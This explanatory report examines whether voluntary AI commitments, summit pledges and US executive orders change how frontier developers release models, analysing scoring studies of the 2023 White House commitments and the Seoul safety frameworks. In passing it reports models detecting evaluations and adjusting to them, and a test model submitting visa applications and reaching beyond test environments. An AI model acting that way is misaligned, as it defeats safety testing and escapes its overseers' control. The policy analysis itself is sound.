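# Do Voluntary Commitments and Executive Orders Change How AI Companies Release Their Models?

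## What non-binding AI policy is and what it asks of developers

Non-binding AI policy consists of government-backed texts that ask AI companies to act in certain ways but set no legal penalty if they don't. Since 2023, the United States, the United Kingdom and other governments have relied on such texts to influence frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level. Most of the texts ask developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before launch, let outsiders examine it, publish the results, and protect its weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run a copy. Some also ask developers to hold a model back if its risks are too high. People disagree about whether any of this changes how companies release their models, and they are often talking about different instruments or using different meanings of "change".

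### The kinds of instrument

The simplest kind of non-binding AI policy is the voluntary commitment, a public promise that a company makes to a government or together with one. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight such promises to the White House, on subjects from testing and security to public reporting. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The signatories intended to keep these promises until regulation on the same issues came into force, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

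A summit commitment is the same sort of promise, made at an international meeting. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 organisations promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a policy on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The full text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), includes a promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company cannot keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. The update log on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

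Summit declarations differ from summit commitments in that governments, not companies, sign them. Eighty-six countries signed the February 2026 New Delhi declaration. It contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted the declaration's emphasis on "industry-led voluntary measures".

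Codes of practice or conduct set out what a responsible developer should do. Wang and colleagues cite the G7's International Code of Conduct and a Canadian code for generative AI as examples. A testing agreement is narrower and lets a government body examine a developer's model. This is called pre-deployment testing if it happens before the public can use the model. Four large developers agreed to pre-deployment testing at the Bletchley summit in Britain in November 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

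Executive orders fit the category of non-binding policy less neatly. An executive order is a US president's binding instruction to federal agencies. It can create a new duty for a private company only if Congress has already granted the president that power in a statute. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), contained both voluntary and binding measures for companies. In section 4.1, Biden told the government's standards institute, NIST, to write safety guidelines, which companies were free to ignore. In section 4.2, he invoked the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, and told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies working on the most powerful models. The reports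 were to cover training plans, the ownership and protection of weights, and the results of red-teaming (structured attempts to find a system's flaws). Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. For cloud providers with foreign customers, Biden relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

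Wang and colleagues therefore class that order as a mandatory measure, alongside the EU's AI Act. However, its section 4.2 required only reporting and did not oblige any developer to postpone or change a release.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), required agencies to design a voluntary framework for AI developers within 60 days. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before those models went to other trusted partners. Under a further clause, the section cannot be read as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The framework was still confidential on 9 September, when a group of policy advocates wrote to Trump asking him to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).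 The term "executive order" identifies who issued a text and to whom, so it doesn't show whether the policy legally binds companies.

Companies may have reasons to comply with a request even when refusing carries no legal penalty. They may fear bad publicity, or expect a law if they refuse. They may also face a credible threat, a sanction that they believe the government can and will use. In autumn 2026 the government made several requests whose backing is hard to classify. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. In October a White House task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility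 will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) said that a test model at Anthropic had prompted the move by submitting visa applications. On 3 December the accord's six signatories accepted dates for what they had promised, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

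| Date | Instrument | Of whom | What it asked | What stood behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Seven companies; 16 by July 2024 | Eight promises on testing, security and public trust | Publicity; Wang and colleagues found no mechanism for monitoring |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Federal agencies and, through them, developers of the largest models | Guidelines from agencies; reports from developers | The Defense Production Act, until the order's repeal in January 2025 |
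| November 2023 | Bletchley testing agreement | Four developers | Access for government testers before release | A public promise |
| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 organisations at first | A published safety framework; no deployment if risks stay too high | A public deadline |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | 86 countries and two international organisations | Support for secure and trustworthy AI | Endorsement only |
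| June 2026 | Trump's order on AI innovation and security | Federal agencies; developers that opt in | Up to 30 days' early government access | Formally nothing: the order disclaims any licensing power |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies | Internal controls, a team to check them, outside audit, board oversight | A "morally binding" signature; possible later law |
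| October 2026 | Task force instruction | AI developers | Reports of incidents | A warning from the White House |
| December 2026 | Deadlines under the accord | The same six companies | Safety team and auditor by 31 December; internal standards and, as an aim, a board review by 31 January | Published dates; still voluntary |

### What to look for in a release

Release practice is what a developer does around a model launch. Much of it is private, but outsiders can look for evidence of six parts.

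- Testing for dangerous abilities. The date matters as much as the result, since a test that finishes after launch cannot inform the decision to launch.
- Outside access. A company that grades its own product has reasons to be lenient, and an independent tester has fewer.
- Safety reporting, usually in a system card, the report on safety and capabilities that a developer publishes with a model. Without one, outsiders can seldom tell which tests took place.
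- Staging, or opening a model to a small group first. Faults can come to light while few people are exposed to them, and if the model is good at finding software flaws, defenders get a head start on attackers.
- Delay. Waiting costs revenue and lets rivals catch up, so a company has little reason to do it for show.
- Withholding a model altogether. This is the strongest response to a danger and also the hardest to observe, because a model that never appears leaves little public record.

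Many promises in the table are only loosely connected to any of these. The eight that companies made to the White House in 2023 include promises to research societal risks and to help with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and the early detection of cancer. A company could keep both in full without changing how it releases its models.

### Three questions in one

Asking whether a pledge "worked" can mean asking three questions, each of which needs different evidence. These are whether the company complied by doing what the text asked, whether the pledge had an effect by leading the company to do something it would not have done otherwise, and whether that change made anything safer.

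A company might promise to let outside experts attack a model before its release. Judging whether it complied requires the wording of the promise and a record of what happened. Politico reported on compliance in April 2024 when it found, as Computer Weekly relayed, that three of the four Bletchley developers had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to. Judging whether the promise had an effect requires an estimate of what the company would have done without it, which records of the testing cannot provide. Wang and colleagues recognize this problem and recommend that signatories publish reports on their actions, partly so that outsiders can learn whether the companies changed course at all. Even if a promise leads to more testing, the model may not be safer, because experts may test thoroughly for the wrong danger or the model may behave differently under test.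 Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust to it.

Whether a company kept a promise is a separate question from whether the promise changed what it did. A company that had always used outside testers can keep a promise to use them without changing anything. Another company might break its promise by publishing a thin, late safety report where the text asked for a full one. If it would otherwise have published nothing, the promise still changed what it did.

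Sociologists have terms for the ways an organisation's pledges can fail. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how organisations adopt formal structures to satisfy the outside world while their daily work goes on much as before, a pattern now called decoupling. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that the term covers two gaps. In a policy–practice gap, an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out. In a means–ends gap, it carries out the policy, but doing so does little to achieve the policy's purpose. Bromley and Powell think the means–ends gap has become the more common and more consequential of the two, and that it draws resources away from an organisation's core goals.

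Symbolic adoption means signing or publishing a policy without changing practice. It is the policy–practice gap seen from the company's side. A developer that publishes a safety framework and then ships a model without running the tests it describes has adopted the framework symbolically. If the developer runs every test on schedule but the tests cannot detect the danger, the gap is between means and ends. An outsider with good records could discover that tests were skipped, but would have to judge the science to discover that they were useless.

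Symbolic adoption does not prove bad faith. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012), which draws on interviews about strategic planning with the leaders of 200 non-profit organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area, attributes it to a lack of will or a lack of capacity. Decoupling can also start far below the executives who sign commitments. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, traces some of it to unclear roles, too few resources and conflicting incentives among staff. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores frontier developers' published policies, cautions that commitments may not translate into practice.

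Closer monitoring does more to close the gap between policy and practice than the gap between practice and its intended goals. Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022) review the research in *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* and find that organisations under growing scrutiny put more effort into policies they first adopted for show, but may still miss the goals behind them. Bromley and colleagues cite the accounting scholar Michael Power's observation that organisations set up special units to deal with auditors, which keeps the audits at a distance from the core work. The same could happen with AI pledges that call for audits. An auditor can also confirm that a developer's controls operate as designed without determining whether they are the right controls.

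### What sceptics and defenders claim

Sceptics say that pledges improve companies' reputations and delay law. A company gets credit as soon as it signs, but following through is optional, so it can keep the easy promises and let the hard ones lapse. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action where a company has changed nothing. Rost compares six ways of governing AI, from rules on sentencing software to voluntary commitments by frontier developers, and describes the commitments as the weakest institutional design of the six, though the ratings are one analyst's judgement. He uses a standard account of accountability, which requires that an independent body be able to impose consequences for poor conduct, and a promise without a penalty doesn't meet that requirement. The argument about delay is more about politics than design, because a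 government that can point to a signed pledge has less need to legislate. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the September accord as making self-regulation Washington's formal response to a run of alarming safety failures, and reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled.

Defenders answer that pledges can be made quickly, build norms, and serve as a first draft of law. The accord is a fair example of that speed. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed over the preceding months that their models had reached beyond test environments, and by the end of September six companies had signed the accord, which included a clause against unintended hacking. Wang and colleagues criticize voluntary measures but grant that they let companies try different ways of meeting a goal, aim at something other than minimal legal risk,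 and work to one standard across several countries. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president made a broader case for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Other defenders expect the terms of pledges to be written into law, and the accord leaves room for that. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has argued for slowing frontier development, signed it and told reporters that it was only "a start".

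## Turning a promise into checks, with the 2023 White House commitments

Many voluntary commitments don't make clear what a company must do to keep them. The first step in judging whether a company kept one is therefore to break its text into yes-or-no questions that an outsider can answer. Wang and colleagues did this for the eight commitments that AI companies made to the White House from 2023 onwards. We can learn a good deal from their scores about which promises companies can show they kept, though some of the results depend heavily on choices the scorers had to make.

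### What the companies promised

The signatories committed to:

1. Red-team major new models before release, with their own staff and with independent experts, for dangers such as help with weapons, hacking, self-replication and bias.
2. Share information with other companies and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.
3. Protect the weights of proprietary and unreleased models against hackers and insiders.
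4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example through watermarks.
6. Publish reports on their models' capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, and safety tests.
7. Prioritise research on risks to society, and protect privacy and children.
8. Develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, and support education about AI.

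Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. Apple signed in July 2024, after launching Apple Intelligence.

The White House changed the scope of the promises between the first two rounds. The July text covered only models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, and listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Read literally, it let a company release a model about as good as GPT-4 without red-teaming it. The September text covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best. The change mattered for the smaller developers in the second round, because they might never have built a model that the July text covered.

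Neither text defined success. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, pointed out in *White House Announces New Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* that the White House announcement also gave no method for holding companies to their commitments.

### From text to yes-or-no questions

Wang and colleagues turned each of 30 excerpts from the commitments into a question, which they call an indicator. The eight commitments yielded 3, 4, 3, 2, 4, 7, 4 and 3 indicators respectively.

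The researchers split the red-teaming commitment into three questions: whether the company red-teams its models internally, whether it uses outside experts, and whether the testing covers every danger on the White House's list. They wrote a criterion for each. Outside red-teaming, for instance, had to be an organised exercise, so a standing offer of rewards for bug reports did not count. Seven of the 16 companies passed on internal testing and eight on external testing, but only OpenAI and Anthropic passed on coverage, a difference that would not have shown up if the researchers had only checked whether each company red-teams its models.

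The researchers used only what companies had disclosed about themselves by 31 December 2024, such as system cards, technical reports, blog posts and usage policies. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They searched by hand and also used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Where a question concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship. A company scored 1 if its documents showed that it met the criterion and 0 if they did not, or if the search found no documents.

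Two of the researchers separately scored 16 companies on 30 questions, each giving a source and a quotation for every score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this rate of agreement substantial, but companies received slightly more than half of the available points, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about half the time. Even with written criteria, the text left considerable room for interpretation.

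### The scores

The companies earned 256 of the 480 points, an average of 53.3%. This is the figure in the results of the version published in October 2025 in the proceedings of AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. The average is 54% in that version's abstract and 52% in the abstract on the journal page for Wang and colleagues' paper.

OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%. Every other company scored below 54%, and Apple came last with four points (13.3%).

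The table breaks down the results by commitment and signing round. The figures for each round are derived from the grid of individual scores in the full version by Wang and colleagues.

| Commitment | Questions | All 16 companies | July 2023 signers (7) | September 2023 signers (8) | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 57% | 21% | 0% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 75% | 38% | 25% |
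| Model weight security | 3 | 17% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewards for outside reports of flaws | 2 | 34% | 71% | 6% | 0% |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% | 100% | 97% | 0% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 76% | 61% | 14% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 71% | 41% | 50% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 43% | 33% | 0% |
| All questions | 30 | 53% | 69% | 45% | 13% |

Weight security had the lowest average, and 11 companies scored zero on it. The published version reports this average as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The difference comes from Palantir, which sells data platforms and does not focus on building its own models. In the full version's grid, Palantir gets all three points by default because it is not a frontier developer, which brings the total to 11 points out of 48, or 22.9%. Without those three points, the total is 8 out of 48, or 17%,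 which fits with 11 companies scoring zero. The bottom row of the table uses the study's totals, so it includes Palantir's three points.

Scores also varied widely within a single commitment. On information sharing, all 16 companies got a point for belonging to a forum on safety standards because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had signed agreements that gave the institute access to their models. On public reporting, every company described what its models could do, which also helps market them, but only five published safety evaluations that covered severe dangers such as chemical or biological weapons.

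The July 2023 signers averaged 69.0% and the September signers 44.6%. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap between members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and non-members. The forum's six members averaged 74.4% and the other ten companies 40.7%. These are largely the same finding, because the forum's members were all the July signers except Inflection, which scored 36.7%, below the September average. We can't tell from the scores whether early signers scored higher because they had signed.

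### What an overall score leaves out

A company that did everything the White House asked except protect its model weights would score 27 out of 30, or 90%. That score looks excellent, even though the company's most powerful model may be easy to steal.

Giving each commitment equal weight does not help much, because the company would then pass seven commitments out of eight and score 87.5%. It does fix one problem with the simple count, which gives more weight to commitments whose text has more parts. Under that count, failing every question on public reporting lowers a company's score by 23 percentage points, while failing every question on rewards for outside reports lowers it by under 7. With equal weights, the average across all companies falls to 49% and Microsoft overtakes Google for third place. Neither method weights commitments by how much harm breaking them could do.

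Another option is to require some evidence on every commitment. Only OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon earned at least one point on all eight. Meta fails because it earned no points for weight security, which seems reasonable. But Anthropic, second overall, also fails because it earned none for using AI to help address society's greatest challenges. Few people worried about dangerous models would consider that as serious as leaving weights unprotected.

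The ten questions on red-teaming and public reporting are more useful than the total score for comparing how companies release models. Anthropic earned all ten points, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia each earned eight, and Microsoft earned six. Nvidia therefore ranks above Microsoft on these questions, although it scored only 50% overall and Microsoft scored 73.3%.

### When a company says nothing

A score of zero may mean that a company did nothing, or only that it published nothing. This ambiguity is the method's most serious problem, because only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, and a company could have kept the other seven without publishing evidence that it had.

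Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it is fair to judge companies on what they disclose, because the companies made these promises publicly and say they support transparency. Companies also control their own scores, since they choose what to publish. Security is the hardest case, because a detailed account of how a company guards its weights could help someone steal them. The researchers note that at least one company met each of the three weight-security questions, which suggests that others could disclose as much without putting their models at risk.

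One way to test this reply is to look at the companies' own answers. In December 2024 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote to ask signatories what they had done about each commitment. It published the answers in a file that opens with Schrantz (2025), an email from Amazon. Six companies replied about the White House commitments: Amazon, Google, Inflection, OpenAI, Palantir and Stability AI. Microsoft answered only about a separate accord on elections.

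Wang and colleagues gave Inflection zero on all three weight-security questions. Inflection replied on 16 January 2025, about two weeks after their cut-off date, that it encrypts its model weights in storage and in transit, and that only authorised staff who have passed extra background checks can handle them. This is only the company's word, but it suggests that at least some of the zeros on weight security reflect poor disclosure rather than poor security.

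Other replies gave less reason to doubt the scores. Google and OpenAI had both scored zero on the question about model weights and insider threats. When asked directly and invited to address each commitment by number, neither mentioned a programme for detecting insider threats. Google described its general security framework and an industry coalition, while OpenAI described restricted access and penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a system.

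Results also depend on how well the scorers search. In its letter to Inflection, the Brennan Center said it had found no materials from the company on the White House commitments, although Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 blog post in which Inflection discussed them. The full version contains a similar slip. Its notes on Amazon report no evidence of external red-teaming, but a few lines later they say that Amazon described using it without giving the results. Amazon also told the Brennan Center, in Schrantz's email, that it had worked with other companies to develop red-teaming methods for weapons risks and model deception. Amazon's zero for external red-teaming looks too harsh, though the criterion required a description of what the outside testers did.

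### When a question does not fit the company

All 16 companies made essentially the same promises, but their businesses differ. Palantir told the Brennan Center that most of the commitments addressed foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on, and that developing such models was not its focus. It would be unfair to give a company with few model weights a zero for failing to protect them, but full marks would also be misleading.

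Wang and colleagues gave all four watermarking points to each of the eight companies whose flagship products did not generate audio or images. Excluding these 32 points from both the earned and available totals leaves 224 of 448 points, which lowers the overall average from 53.3% to 50%. The effect on individual companies can be larger. Inflection received four of its 11 points this way, and it told the Brennan Center that it had no formal watermarking system. The eight companies whose flagship products did generate audio or images still averaged about 84% on watermarking, so the strong result does not depend on the rule. Apple was the only one of these eight to score zero.

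The Brennan Center handled this problem better when it rated a different pledge, the 2024 accord in which 27 technology companies promised to combat deceptive AI content in elections. Its *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that staff marked a commitment "not applicable" if it made no sense for a company. For example, they did not expect Arm, which designs computer processors, to have a policy on deceptive posts. They also allowed a middle rating for partial progress. But they were more trusting about evidence. According to the center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), they accepted companies' written claims as truthful and did not check them against outside information. The Brennan Center had also asked about the White House commitments, but it published ratings only for the elections accord, so there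 is no second set of scores to compare with those of Wang and colleagues.

### What a yes or no misses

Two companies can earn the same point for very different efforts. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first signing, gives the example of bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment but excluded important safety problems such as jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. In the study, Google and Meta each got one of the two points for rewarding outside reports, and Microsoft got both.

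The two reviews, though careful, gave opposite answers to the yes-or-no question of whether OpenAI's bounty programme covered problems with its models. Stein-Perlman said the programme excluded them. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points, citing a 2023 page as evidence that the programme had expanded to include model issues. The reviewers may have meant different things by a model issue, or the programme may have changed.

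The scores also don't measure timing or effort. Transformer relayed a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into a single week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The study gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming based on a different model, o1, and the company's network of outside testers. A score based on one flagship model provides little evidence of how a company treated its other models.

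The choice of flagship models is another difficulty. The full version scores Google on Gemini 1.0 even though the cut-off was the end of 2024, and Google's reply to the Brennan Center pointed to a model card for the later Gemini 1.5. It scores Microsoft on Phi-4, a small model that the July 2023 commitments probably did not cover, since they applied only to models beyond the industry frontier.

The scorers also had to make close calls, and some look inconsistent. Cohere said it limited access to cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools to employees who needed it, but it got no point for restricting access to weights, because infrastructure is not the same as weights. Google got the point for a statement about limiting access to necessary personnel, although the researchers' note on it does not mention weights either. Google lost a point on the coverage of its red-teaming because its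 tests left out the effects of tool use, but the note explaining Anthropic's point does not mention tool use.

Wang and colleagues concede that yes-or-no scores are reductive, but argue that narrow questions leave less room for subjective judgement than a scale would. They published every score with its reasons so that others could build a different scoring system from the same material. This openness is a strength of the study, and the inconsistencies above are visible only because of it. Correcting a handful of them would not change the broad results.

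The press reviews support much of what the study found. Transformer reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could replicate themselves, a danger the commitments name, and the study found the same gap. Meta answered that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor to self-replication. Grant Fergusson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center complained to Transformer that outsiders did not know the results of companies' red-teaming. By the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues could find such results from only five companies.

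MIT Technology Review also reviewed the commitments after a year, questioning the seven original signatories, six of which replied. The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* summarises the magazine's conclusion that companies were doing more red-teaming and watermarking. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found less progress on information sharing, outside reports of flaws and public reporting.

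This seems at odds with the table, in which the July signers did better on public reporting (76%) than on red-teaming (57%). But four of the seven reporting questions were fairly easy, asking only whether a company described its models' capabilities, limitations, appropriate uses and inappropriate uses. The July signers earned 89% of the points on those four. On the other three, about safety evaluations, societal risks and the results of adversarial tests, they earned 57%, the same as for red-teaming. All 16 companies together earned 86% on the easier four and 35% on the harder three. Companies were much more likely to publish information that customers would want than information that safety researchers would want.

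### Writing promises that outsiders can check

Wang and colleagues recommend three things to governments that seek voluntary commitments. The first is to be precise about the goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. The 2023 commitments include protecting children, for example, but don't specify how. The researchers gave Meta the point for this commitment because it works with child-protection organisations, while noting that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They came to doubt whether such broad promises mean anything.

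They also recommend tailoring commitments to particular companies or to companies with the same role in the supply chain. The White House partly did this in 2024, when it obtained pledges against AI-generated sexual images that gave Meta and Microsoft different duties. With tailored commitments, the scorers would not have had to decide what Palantir owed the public on the security of model weights.

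The third recommendation is public verification, such as a report from each company six months after signing. Some companies already publish such accounts, and Wang and colleagues single out an Anthropic web page that matches the company's actions to its promises. Others gave themselves too much credit. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce took credit for a bug bounty without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems.

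Regular reports would also show whether companies still consider themselves bound. In November 2024, US companies said they were working to fulfil the commitments, while former employees and board members were warning lawmakers, according to *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* (Miller, 2024). Yet as Donald Trump prepared to return to office, FedScoop found only a handful of companies willing to comment publicly on whether they were sticking to promises made under President Biden. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody formally cancelled the commitments.

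A company's report on itself makes its claims easier to find but doesn't show that they are true. Wang and colleagues could check whether OpenAI described a system for controlling access to its weights, but not whether the system worked. After its experience with the elections accord, the Brennan Center recommended that signatories to any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits, with experts from universities and civil society supervising the auditors.

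## Checking a promise with a deadline, with the Seoul safety frameworks

A promise to publish a particular document by a particular date is easier to check than most of what companies promised the White House. If a company promised to publish a document by February and nobody can find one in March, it has broken its promise. Outsiders can also judge the document itself, although people who have graded the same documents don't always agree.

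Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024 promised to publish a safety framework by a deadline. Twelve of the 20 eventual signatories published one. Far fewer wrote one that would help an outsider tell when a model had become too dangerous to release.

### What the companies promised

The safety frameworks were due by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, and existing ones counted. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, developers would publish "unless they have already done so". In the text archived by AGORA, the companies also promised to:

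- set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how they chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them;
- explain how they would keep risks below the thresholds;
- describe what they would do if a model reached a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy it at all;
- make public how they were carrying all this out, and what part outsiders played in it.

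A footnote adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

Only the framework had a deadline. Nobody can test the promise not to deploy a dangerous model until a company has a model whose risks it can't bring below its own threshold. A company could publish its framework on time and still break the wider promise by leaving out the thresholds.

The commitments let companies withhold details that would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information, and change their approach if they publish their reasons. They cover only frontier models, defined as those that match or exceed the most advanced available. But every signatory agreed to publish a framework, and the text makes no exception for companies without a frontier model, so having only weaker models is not a very convincing reason not to publish one.

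*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a commentary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum when the text came out, identifies a bigger gap. The location of the thresholds and the adequacy of the safeguards matter most in a framework, and both are hard to write into a commitment. The commentary also says a company could publish a basically meaningless framework without anyone noticing.

### Who published a framework

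METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed policies of this kind in 2023 and tracks who has published one. The December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts 12 published frameworks among the 20 signatories (the original 16 and four that joined later). METR (2025) had also counted 12 that March. Its running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had published nothing and treats IBM and Samsung as partial cases.

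| Record | Original signatories (16) | Later joiners (4) | Date of latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a framework before or at the time of the pledge | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google (May 2024) | None | December 2025 |
| Published in the week before the deadline | Meta (3 February 2025), Microsoft (8 February 2025) | None | December 2025 |
| Published by March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Naver | Magic, Nvidia | December 2025 |
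| Published a draft in February 2025 and a final version in August | xAI | None | December 2025 |
| Published something related, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung | None | METR's index, 2025 |
| Published nothing | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu (now Z.ai) | 01.AI, MiniMax | December 2025; June 2026 for Mistral and Z.ai |

The exact dates come from a March 2026 copy of METR's index, which Longterm Wiki stores as *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*. Amazon, Cohere, G42 and Naver were at most seven weeks late, because METR had counted their frameworks by the end of March 2025.

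xAI is harder to classify. It had a document out in February 2025, but called it a draft and took until August to replace it. Anyone who accepts the draft would say that xAI met the deadline, and anyone who wanted a policy in force would say that it was six months late. IBM and Samsung raise a similar question about what counts as a framework. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. If both count, 12 of the 16 original signatories published something, or 75%. If neither does, the figure is ten, or 63%.

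Three of those ten already had frameworks when they signed, so signing can't by itself explain why those three have them. Seven of the other 13 original signatories later published one.

There is less doubt about the companies that published nothing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, lists Mistral and Z.ai as signatories that still had no published framework. By then they were almost 16 months late. The index covers only nine companies, so it doesn't update the record for the other four.

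It also matters which version of a framework someone checks, because a company can meet its deadline with one version and make release decisions under another. METR's *Published company policies*, the newest form of its index, lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4. Five of the nine date from February 2026 or later.

### What the frameworks contain

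Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, announced grades for the 16 original signatories. The highest was Anthropic's B-, and six organisations got an F. The group concluded that ten of the 16, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment.

METR counts Meta and xAI among the companies that published a framework. METR recorded only whether a framework existed, while the Midas Project also checked whether it covered everything the company had promised. Six of the original signatories had no framework for severe risks. If all six are among the ten companies the Midas Project faulted, the other four published frameworks that fell short.

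METR also recorded which common elements each framework includes. Three of them closely match the Seoul text: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development. The table below shows these elements alongside two sets of quality grades. The percentages come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on risk management. The letters are the Future of Life Institute's 2026 grades for safety frameworks.

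| Company | Thresholds | Halts deployment | Halts development | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% | Not graded |
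| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% | D |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% | Not graded |

Only six of the 12 frameworks contain all three elements, and Cohere's contains none. Cohere produced the required document but left out the thresholds it was supposed to include.

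Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. The researchers scored each criterion from 0%, if the framework didn't mention the subject, to 100%, and gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Two of them did the first scoring, and two others reviewed every score.

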